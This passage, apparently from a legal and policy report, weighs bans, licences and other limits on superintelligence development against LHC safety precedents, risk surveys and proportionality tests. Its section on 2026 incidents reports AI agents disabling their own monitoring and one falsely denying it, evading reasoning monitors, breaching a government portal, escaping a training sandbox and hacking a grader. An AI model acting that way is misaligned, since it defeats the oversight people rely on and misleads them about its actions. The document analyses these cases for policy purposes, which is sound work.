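A limit of 10^-15 assumes that somebody can show a risk to be that small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, doubt it. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability that people actually care about is

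P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe is unlikely, so we put the chance of one in that case at 1 in 1,000 too. The case where the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

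A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they checked every paper as closely as leading journals do, and many errors never lead to a retraction. The strangelet calculation took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument did have a gap, because the physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, when observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the American collider had been running for five years. Their bound on the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

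For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be so confident and asked for more analysis before the launch. They also praised the 2008 safety paper for using several arguments that back each other up, since a mistake in one would not be enough to make the machine dangerous.

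The method's weakness is that it requires the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety does not mean that a black hole will form. The method might also seem to forbid dropping a pencil when combined with Kent's limit, because any argument has more than a one in a million billion chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way that dropping a pencil could end the world, and that *not* dropping it might just as well do so. That reply is convincing, but it means that their method first needs a test of plausibility, much like the one the German judges used.

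### How a court could judge

Johnson agrees that very small calculated probabilities mean little, but he thinks courts can still judge these cases. He would have judges examine the people who vouch for the experiment instead of deciding the physics. CERN's 2008 safety group had five members, all from its own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", and CERN officials had instructions to describe the probability of a disaster as zero instead of very small. Johnson would also have judges consider how complicated the safety argument is, because each judgment call in it is another chance for bias.

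He also suggests comparing what scientists say about their own work with what they say elsewhere. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall was confident that the collider was safe, but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts overlook unlikely events and have conflicts of interest.

A judge can ask these questions without knowing physics and use the answers to decide how far to trust an assessment, but not to show that it is wrong. About half of the world's particle physicists did their research at CERN, so an expert with no connection to it would have been hard to find, and the critics could be biased too.

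American judges can stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. Johnson cites a 1946 case in which a coal company was digging under a mountainside above a railway in Kentucky. The trial judge refused to stop it because a landslide would kill someone only if it hit a passing train, which was improbable. The appeals court reversed, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But nobody doubted that mountains can slide onto railways. The hazard was familiar and only its timing was uncertain, as in the nuclear cases that the Karlsruhe court distinguished.

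### Plausible and hypothetical risks in European law

European Union law makes a similar distinction for governments that want to restrict something. Its leading case is the Pfizer judgment of 2002. Farmers were giving animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster, and in 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission for this. It feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. Pfizer, the manufacturer, pointed out that the Union's own scientific committee saw no immediate danger.

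The company lost. The court held that officials may act before a risk has proved real. They may also depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they support their reasons with evidence of comparable quality. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk; the available scientific data must adequately support the risk, even if they do not prove it. In this case there were studies of resistant bacteria and of how resistance could spread, although scientists still disagreed about whether feeding the drug to animals endangered patients.

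The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle describes the same sequence for officials. They identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the scientific evidence as fully as they can, and turn to precaution only if the evidence is too uncertain to determine the risk. How much risk society should accept is then a political decision.

This threshold concerns the quality of the evidence more than the size of the probability. A danger with a 1 in 10,000 chance could meet the threshold if scientists understood how it would come about, while an unsupported guess of 20% could fail. Surveys of expert opinion on AI are therefore only part of the evidence, and a European court would also want to know what those opinions are based on.

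### What researchers and forecasters expect

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15% of those invited. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament of 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants debated for months and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

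| Group | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes one of these outcomes | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

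The researchers' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave a higher probability to AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control than to AI causing either outcome in any way, though the second probability includes the first and so cannot be lower. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently mattered a great deal.

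The superforecasters in the tournament put the risk at about an eighth of the AI experts' estimate, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The superforecasters' record on AI is not a reason to prefer their lower figure. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this does not show that they underestimated the danger.

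Forecasters still disagree about the timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Others expect trouble much sooner. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that models rewarded for high scores rather than for actually helping people are learning to game the grading. A takeover is not the same as extinction. In a 2023 essay, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%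 and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%.

Some computer scientists consider all such numbers useless for policy, for reasons the previous section examined. The numbers are too unreliable for any formula that uses them to give a precise result, but they are far above the limits in the collider debate. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the lowest figure in the table, would mean an expected 30 million deaths among 8 billion people, compared with the 120 that Kent found unacceptable. Even if the true risk were about 190,000 times smaller, it would only match the bound he criticised.

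### Signs of lost control in 2026

A court that wanted more than opinions could now look at how AI systems behave. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the Australian government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

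Two later cases are closer to what people mean by loss of control. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety systems monitoring them. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent in finishing their work, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

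The following month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, the safety document released with it, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Bengio and colleagues named three conditions for loss of control: dangerous abilities, a propensity to use them, and access that allows harm. There is now some evidence for each. Agents already work inside real computer systems, sometimes get around safeguards without being asked, and can sometimes evade monitors. A far more capable agent could be dangerous even without a wish for power, if it treated a monitor as an obstacle to its task.

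The 19 published cases are much weaker evidence of extinction risk than of misbehaviour. In these cases, people discovered what had happened and could still respond. For everyone to die, a system would have to resist correction after people had noticed the problem, acquire the means to kill billions, and then use those means, whether on purpose or as a side effect of something else. The cases provide almost no evidence about how likely these further steps are. Nor can anyone calculate a rate of misbehaviour from them, because the number of tasks the agents completed properly is unknown and some incidents may never have been discovered.

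Gray Swan, a security company, does publish rates. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios, and the results range from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. This wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, though cheating on a task is not an attempt to take over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, and the agents reduced all ten. But the agents worked on small models and on failures that people already knew how to measure. The failures that matter most for extinction might be ones that nobody can measure yet.

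### AI that speeds up AI research

Many people expect AI systems that do AI research to lead to superintelligence, with each generation helping to build a better one. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined this with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of this acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

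In November, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had already done.

Faster research leaves less time to respond to danger, though it is not direct evidence of extinction risk because it does not make a system hostile. If progress doubles in speed, models will advance as much in the two years a regulator needs to write a rule as they previously would have in four. Small failures are also less likely to give people enough warning, since the next generation of systems may already exist before anyone understands how the last one failed. But doubling the speed of well-defined tasks is not a runaway process. Research also depends on computing power and on judgment about what to try, which AI may not speed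 up as much.

The assessment also illustrates Johnson's concern. METR is more independent of Anthropic than CERN's safety group was of CERN. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help others speed up their own work. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still cannot check the most important part.

### How AI differs from the collider

The biggest difference from particle colliders is that nobody has a safety argument for superintelligence like the one from cosmic rays. Particles had been colliding in nature for billions of years, and astronomers could observe the results. There is no similar natural record of minds that outperform humans at nearly everything. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere in 1945 could at least compare how much energy the reaction would gain and lose. AI companies have no comparable equation,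 so there is no tiny official probability for Ord and colleagues to correct.

Their formula also applies to arguments about AI, where it makes extreme estimates of the risk more moderate. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an argument that people will always keep control of AI, and would put the risk of extinction at 10% if the argument were wrong. That person should put the overall risk at about 1%, even if the argument would rule out extinction if it were sound. Now suppose someone is 40% sure of an argument that puts the risk at 95%, and would otherwise put it at 2%. The overall risk is then about 39%. These figures are only illustrations, but confidence in either conclusion has to account for how often such arguments turn out to be wrong.

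Warnings about AI also have more support among experts than warnings about the black hole did. Hardly any physicists believed in the black hole, and the few who did were mostly outsiders. The people who warn of extinction from AI include some of those who did most to create the technology, and thousands of ordinary researchers put the chance at a few per cent. As the critics in the previous section pointed out, people may enter the field because they already believe in AI's power. This is a reason to give less weight to the number of researchers who are worried, but not to treat their warnings as isolated.

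The American space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, may be a closer comparison. Engineers had warned that cold could make its seals fail, and managers launched anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and that officials often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgment. It also answers the worry that taking tiny risks seriously would prohibit almost everything, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But the engineers knew of a specific part that had shown damage on earlier flights. The misbehaviour of 2026 is a warning of that kind about losing control of AI agents, but not yet about extinction.

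Some differences favour the company. The collider promised knowledge and few practical benefits, while the company promises cures, so a government could reasonably accept more risk from it than Kent's limits allow. A stable black hole, if one had formed, could have grown unnoticed inside the Earth, and nobody could have removed it. AI developers, by contrast, can build their systems in stages and look for trouble at each one, although that helps only if they stop when they find it.

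By the German judges' standards, a warning about superintelligence is much more credible than the one about the collider. Its supporters have published a mechanism, defended it against objections and made claims about deception and evasion that others can test. It does not contradict the field's established knowledge. It is harder to judge whether the warning meets the European requirement of adequate scientific support. The evidence for a risk of losing control is strong enough to justify precautions, but the claim that losing control could lead to extinction still depends mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist.

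The most damaging evidence comes from the company's own engineers, who admit that they cannot rule out killing everyone. A government that followed the Karlsruhe rule could not call that outcome practically impossible, and it would have to take suitable precautions without waiting for better estimates. If it was paying for the project, it would have to withdraw. But the rule leaves the choice of precautions largely to the government. A citizen who demanded a complete ban would probably lose if officials had investigated the danger thoroughly and could show that strict licensing would contain it.

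## Whether limits short of a ban would protect enough

A government that must take precautions but may choose which ones could let the company build its system in stages and halt development whenever the safety work falls behind. Supporters of this approach hope to keep most of the cures and remove most of the danger. By late 2026 they included the heads of several leading AI companies, the UN Secretary-General and the sponsors of three proposals in the US Congress. They disagree about who should set the limits and what should happen to a company that ignores them.

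### The case for building slowly

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the fullest case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that during a test run that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attacks hurt nobody, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

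In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how people train a system, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of dice with fixed odds.

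The argument relies heavily on the claim that a ban protects people only while it lasts, whereas knowing how to make a system safe protects them afterwards too. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because using the models available then to study alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

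Limits might also protect people as effectively as a ban that sometimes fails. In the earlier example, a development path includes 20 systems, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction, for a combined risk of about 18%. If inspectors stopped nine in ten of the dangerous systems in time, the risk would fall to about 2%. A ban with a one-in-nine chance of collapsing and leaving the original risk in place would do no better. These numbers are invented, but any fair comparison has to give the ban a realistic failure rate too.

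Part of Amodei's reasoning supports a longer stop than he wants. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If that is right, researchers have years of work left on existing systems, and a law could forbid more capable ones without interrupting that work. His case against a pause would then depend on his other arguments, that rivals would keep building and that patients would have to wait for treatments.

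Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk very small. Anthropic's strategy depends on that being true. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. His argument therefore supports limits only if a government enforces them.

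### What each measure would require

The main proposals differ in what they ask of the company, and also in what happens if officials are slow or undecided.

| Measure | What the company must do | If officials have not yet decided |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its tests, risks and incidents | The project continues |
| Power to block | Submit its system for testing | The project continues |
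| Licence with proof of safety | Convince a regulator before it starts | The project waits |
| Computing cap | Use no more than a set amount of computing | The cap applies anyway |
| Capability limit | Stop at an agreed level until safeguards catch up | It depends on who judges the safeguards |

Disclosure is the mildest limit short of a ban. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, would require developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results, and explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks. California and New York already require this much. The framework would also require companies to report regularly on their overall risks and engage independent evaluators. The government also needs staff who can understand what companies disclose. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the federal centre that tests AI models at least $84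 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

A power to block lets the government act on what it learns. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. By November he wanted the government to be able to block a model's internal training and use as well as its release. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, adds that Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The government would still have to find an unacceptable risk before it could stop anything, so the company would go ahead if the evidence were too thin to support a finding either way.

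A licensing system could instead put the burden of proof on companies. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, wrote a detailed plan for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes forbidding companies to build powerful systems until they have given a regulator positive evidence that the extinction risk is acceptably low. The proposal is modelled on nuclear power. Under the American nuclear regulator's 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying from cancer. For AI, Miotti suggests that a company might have to show how its system reaches conclusions, or make a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative.

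Miotti combines the licence with a cap on computing power. Developers could work as usual below a "danger threshold" and would need a licence above it. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", only a single international institute, which he calls MAGIC, could build models. He recommended setting the moratorium threshold at 10^24 operations, the same figure that MIRI later used. The plan also includes a "kill switch", meaning the staff, contacts and legal powers to halt a training run or withdraw a model quickly. Governments would practise using it, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

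A cap on training computation is easy to state and fairly easy to check, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. But a fixed cap allows more capable models as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods make training about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve about as much after three years as 2 × 10^26 would have at the start. Miotti expected this problem and wanted the institute to keep adjusting the threshold. His cap of 10^24 operations was also strict from the beginning. Leading developers passed that level years ago, so for them the proposal amounts to a ban outside the institute.

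### Limits on speed and on capability

Amodei has most recently proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems without human involvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

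If a company finishes a leading model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research for about 8% of the cycle, and a 90-day wait for about half. The company could still use the previous model for that research during the wait. A short wait mainly gives researchers time to notice something wrong with a new model before the company uses it to develop the next one.

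In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

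Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model predicts one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. If *p*ₜ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ,

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that no company's model could go below without adequate safeguards. Unlike a computing cap, the measure would register gains from more efficient training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures although they help its competitors, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports with approval.

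Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well, and it learns to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

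A limit on loss alone could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, such as the reward gaming that Christiano fears. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov uses models that anyone can download to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as among the leading models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the big companies, a year under the cap would bring at least six months of ordinary progress. It could easily bring more, because companies would put their money into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

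Pachocki's version partly meets this objection because, by Kaplan's account, he would base the limits on loss *and other measurements*. The larger gap is enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the text so far, but too harsh on the principle, which would stop a company that could not demonstrate its safeguards.

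### Where the proposals stand

Members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
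- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long wait if progress has doubled in speed, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests.

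Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the prospects of all three. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University whom Stanton quotes, expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes, so supporters would need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

International agreements are weaker still. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

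The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" in September, the same week that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Aguirre welcomed the September appeals but thought that licences should be required before both development and release, and that countries should bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. Countries have not yet agreed on any international limits for companies to follow.

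### What the American ban would catch

The proportionality test can be applied to three measures: a ban, a licence that requires proof of safety, and disclosure alone. All three pursue a legitimate aim. The suitability requirement is also easy for a ban to satisfy, because Lord Reed's version of the test requires only a rational connection between the measure and its aim. A national ban would remove at least one developer from the race, which lowers the danger unless the project moves abroad.

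Necessity is harder, and much depends on what the ban covers. The summary that Sanders and Casar published defines a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they do. Taken literally, this includes products people already use every day. Miotti reports that in 2023 GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of a university entrance test. Three years later, Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". A prosecutor could reasonably call law, mathematics, programming and translation a broad range of domains.

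The words about modification widen the definition further, because a model that does not meet it alone may do so once somebody adds a search engine, a memory and a few hundred copies of the model. Its developer would have to predict what other people could add, and would risk 20 years in prison if the prediction were wrong.

The bill's later wording is narrower, because it covers only systems that outperform humans in *most* cognitive domains or tasks. It still does not say which humans count or how a court should divide thinking into domains. The leading models probably already qualify on written work if the comparison is with an average adult, but probably not if it is with the best specialist in every field. Years of technical progress separate these two standards, and people are entitled to know which one the law applies. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague, and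 European human rights law requires that people be able to foresee what a restriction forbids.

A broad definition also weakens the ban at the necessity step. If the definition covers a harmless translation service, a narrower ban would protect people equally well while restricting less. ControlAI's British draft avoids this by defining superintelligence by its ability to defeat the state's security forces. The American bill's second test, whether a system could disempower humanity, is similar. These tests target the real danger, but a company could hardly establish that its system has such an ability before building it.

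A computing threshold has the opposite strengths. A developer knows in advance how many operations a training run will use, and an inspector can check. But the number of operations is only loosely related to danger. Kaplan writes that most of Anthropic's models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Under the most defensible ban, officials would probably use computing power or another early sign to choose which projects to examine, and a definition based on dangerous abilities to decide which to prohibit.

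### Proof before the dangerous step

A carefully drafted ban still fails the necessity step if a licence would work equally well. In theory it would, because a regulator that licensed only safe systems would prevent every disaster that a ban would. But Miotti concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", so for now no company could get a licence that required proof of safety. The licensing rule would act as a ban, though one with clearer terms for when a company could proceed.

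The regulator could accept weaker evidence, such as good test results and an emergency plan. Some companies would then qualify for a licence, but some risk would remain, so licensing would protect people less well than a ban. A ban would therefore pass the necessity step under its strict wording. Under Lord Reed's wording, the judge would have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even though nobody can calculate its size.

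When approval is required matters as much as the standard of proof. Under the MONITOR Act, approval comes before release, which suits a danger that begins when the public gets access. But loss of control could begin earlier. By OpenAI's account, one of its agents escaped from the isolated environment in which the company was training it, and in September the company responded by pausing work on its strongest models, including both training and tests. A review just before that model's release would have come too late to prevent the escape. A licence can therefore replace a ban only if it covers training and internal use, as Amodei's blocking power and Aguirre's licences would.

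Supporters of licensing can answer that each new model is only a little more capable than the last, so tests on the current one are evidence about the next. In the September pause, for example, people noticed trouble while they could still stop. This is a serious argument for small steps with a check at each, but it is much weaker if AI-driven research produces sudden jumps in capability, or if models behave better when they recognise a test.

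A court should compare limits short of a ban with a ban that the government could actually enforce. If companies would train dangerous systems in secret or abroad, a ban would also leave some risk, and a strict licence might protect people just as well. The side that relies on such a comparison has to produce evidence for it, which Sweden failed to do in the *Enhorn* case.

A duty only to disclose is easy to justify as a restriction on the company. It contributes something to safety, hardly any legal duty would be milder, and publishing test results costs a rich company little. But a state also has a positive obligation to protect life, and for that disclosure alone looks too weak. German constitutional lawyers call the rule against the state doing too little the *Untermaßverbot*, and the Constitutional Court applied it in a 1993 judgment on abortion. A company could publicly report that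 its system might escape, and then switch it on, without breaking a law that required only disclosure. After such a report, the government could also no longer claim that it could not have foreseen the danger.

### Alexy's weight formula

If both a ban and a licence survive the necessity step, the judge has to balance what each protects against what it costs. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, turned this step into a formula in the early 2000s. For two principles in conflict, here freedom of research (1) and protection of life (2), it is

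weight of 1 against 2 = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂).

*I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with freedom, and *I*₂ is how seriously life would suffer without it. *W* is each principle's abstract weight, apart from the case at hand. *R* is how reliable each side's premises are. If the result is above 1, freedom outweighs life and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, the two sides are tied, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

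He gives interference three values: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Reliability is 1 if the premises are certain, ½ if they are plausible, and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. One of his examples is the health warning on cigarette packets, which interferes lightly with the makers' freedom and prevents serious harm. With equal abstract weights and certain premises, the result is ¼, so the warning is clearly proportionate.

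In the company's case, we can class a ban, for illustration, as a serious interference, a licence as a moderate one and disclosure as a light one. We also assume that each measure certainly restricts the company, that the abstract weights are equal and, generously to disclosure, that each measure would prevent the disaster. Extinction is serious, so *I*₂ is 4.

| Measure | Danger certain | Danger plausible | Danger not evidently false |
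|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Licence | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Disclosure | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

On these assumptions, the case for a ban can never outweigh the case against it. Even if extinction were certain without a ban, the result would be a stalemate, and any doubt about the danger makes the ban disproportionate. This happens because the scale cannot reflect how much worse extinction is than a single death. Both count as serious, the highest score, while the certainty term can fall by half and then by half again.

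A defender of the formula could give life a greater abstract weight than freedom of research, which many lawyers would accept. With a weight of 4 to 1, the ban passes at 0.5 if the danger is plausible. But the extra weight would support every measure that protects anyone's life, including a ban on a laboratory that might kill one person, so it does not distinguish extinction from a single death. Uncertainty about the *benefits* can also matter. If the ban's main cost is the loss of cures that are themselves only plausible, *R*₁ falls to ½ and a plausible danger brings the ban back to a stalemate.

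Raising the top of the scale changes the results quickly. At the lowest level of certainty, a ban passes if extinction scores more than 16, which makes it more than four times as bad as a serious interference with research. Almost everybody would agree that it is. If the score rose in proportion to the number of deaths, 8 billion deaths would score 32 billion, and the ban would pass by a margin of 2 billion to 1.

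An uncapped scale also leads to an absurd result, because the certainty term never falls below ¼. If someone described a machine that would end the world, the enormous score for that loss would justify banning the machine unless the story was evidently false. Judges could also let certainty fall without limit and treat it as a probability *p*. If *L* is the loss and *B* is the benefit the ban gives up, the formula becomes *B*/(*p* × *L*), which exceeds 1 exactly when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. This is the expected-value comparison again, and it depends on a probability that nobody knows. Treating certainty as a probability also changes the meaning of Alexy's term, since people can be quite certain of their premises and still conclude that a risk is small.

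The German judges' approach to the particle collider avoids both results, because they tested whether the warning was credible before they considered the size of the harm. If courts applied Alexy's formula in the same order, they would ignore even an enormous danger when the warning was not credible, and would not cap the harm they counted when it was. A well-drafted ban on superintelligence could then pass the balancing step, but a ban based on an untestable story could not.

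### Time limits and review

A government can also reduce the interference by making the ban temporary. Suppose a two-year ban counts as a moderate interference, because researchers can resume their work and most patients would wait longer for a cure but still get it. Its score in the table above then falls to that of a licence. A plausible danger produces a stalemate, even on the capped scale, so the legislature may choose the ban. If the government keeps renewing the ban, the interference grows more serious, and the evidence should have to grow stronger too. Alexy likewise holds that a more serious interference with a right needs more certain premises.

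Courts take duration into account. The German pandemic curfews that the Constitutional Court upheld were due to expire within a few months, applied only in districts where infections had passed a set level, and ended when infections fell. By contrast, renewal every six months did not save the isolation order in the *Enhorn* case. Regular renewal helps only if somebody seriously considers each time whether a milder measure would now be enough.

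Under the World Trade Organization's food-safety agreement, a government that restricts a product on insufficient evidence must seek the information it lacks and review the measure within a reasonable time. A ban on superintelligence could carry the same obligation. The government would then have to pay for research into controlling AI and proving systems safe, because without that research the evidence would be the same at each review.

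This matters especially for bans that end when a condition is met, as MIRI's draft treaty and the *Statement on Superintelligence* propose. Such bans are more proportionate than the permanent American one. But if a ban also stopped the research needed to meet its condition, it would be permanent in practice, and a judge should treat it as permanent.

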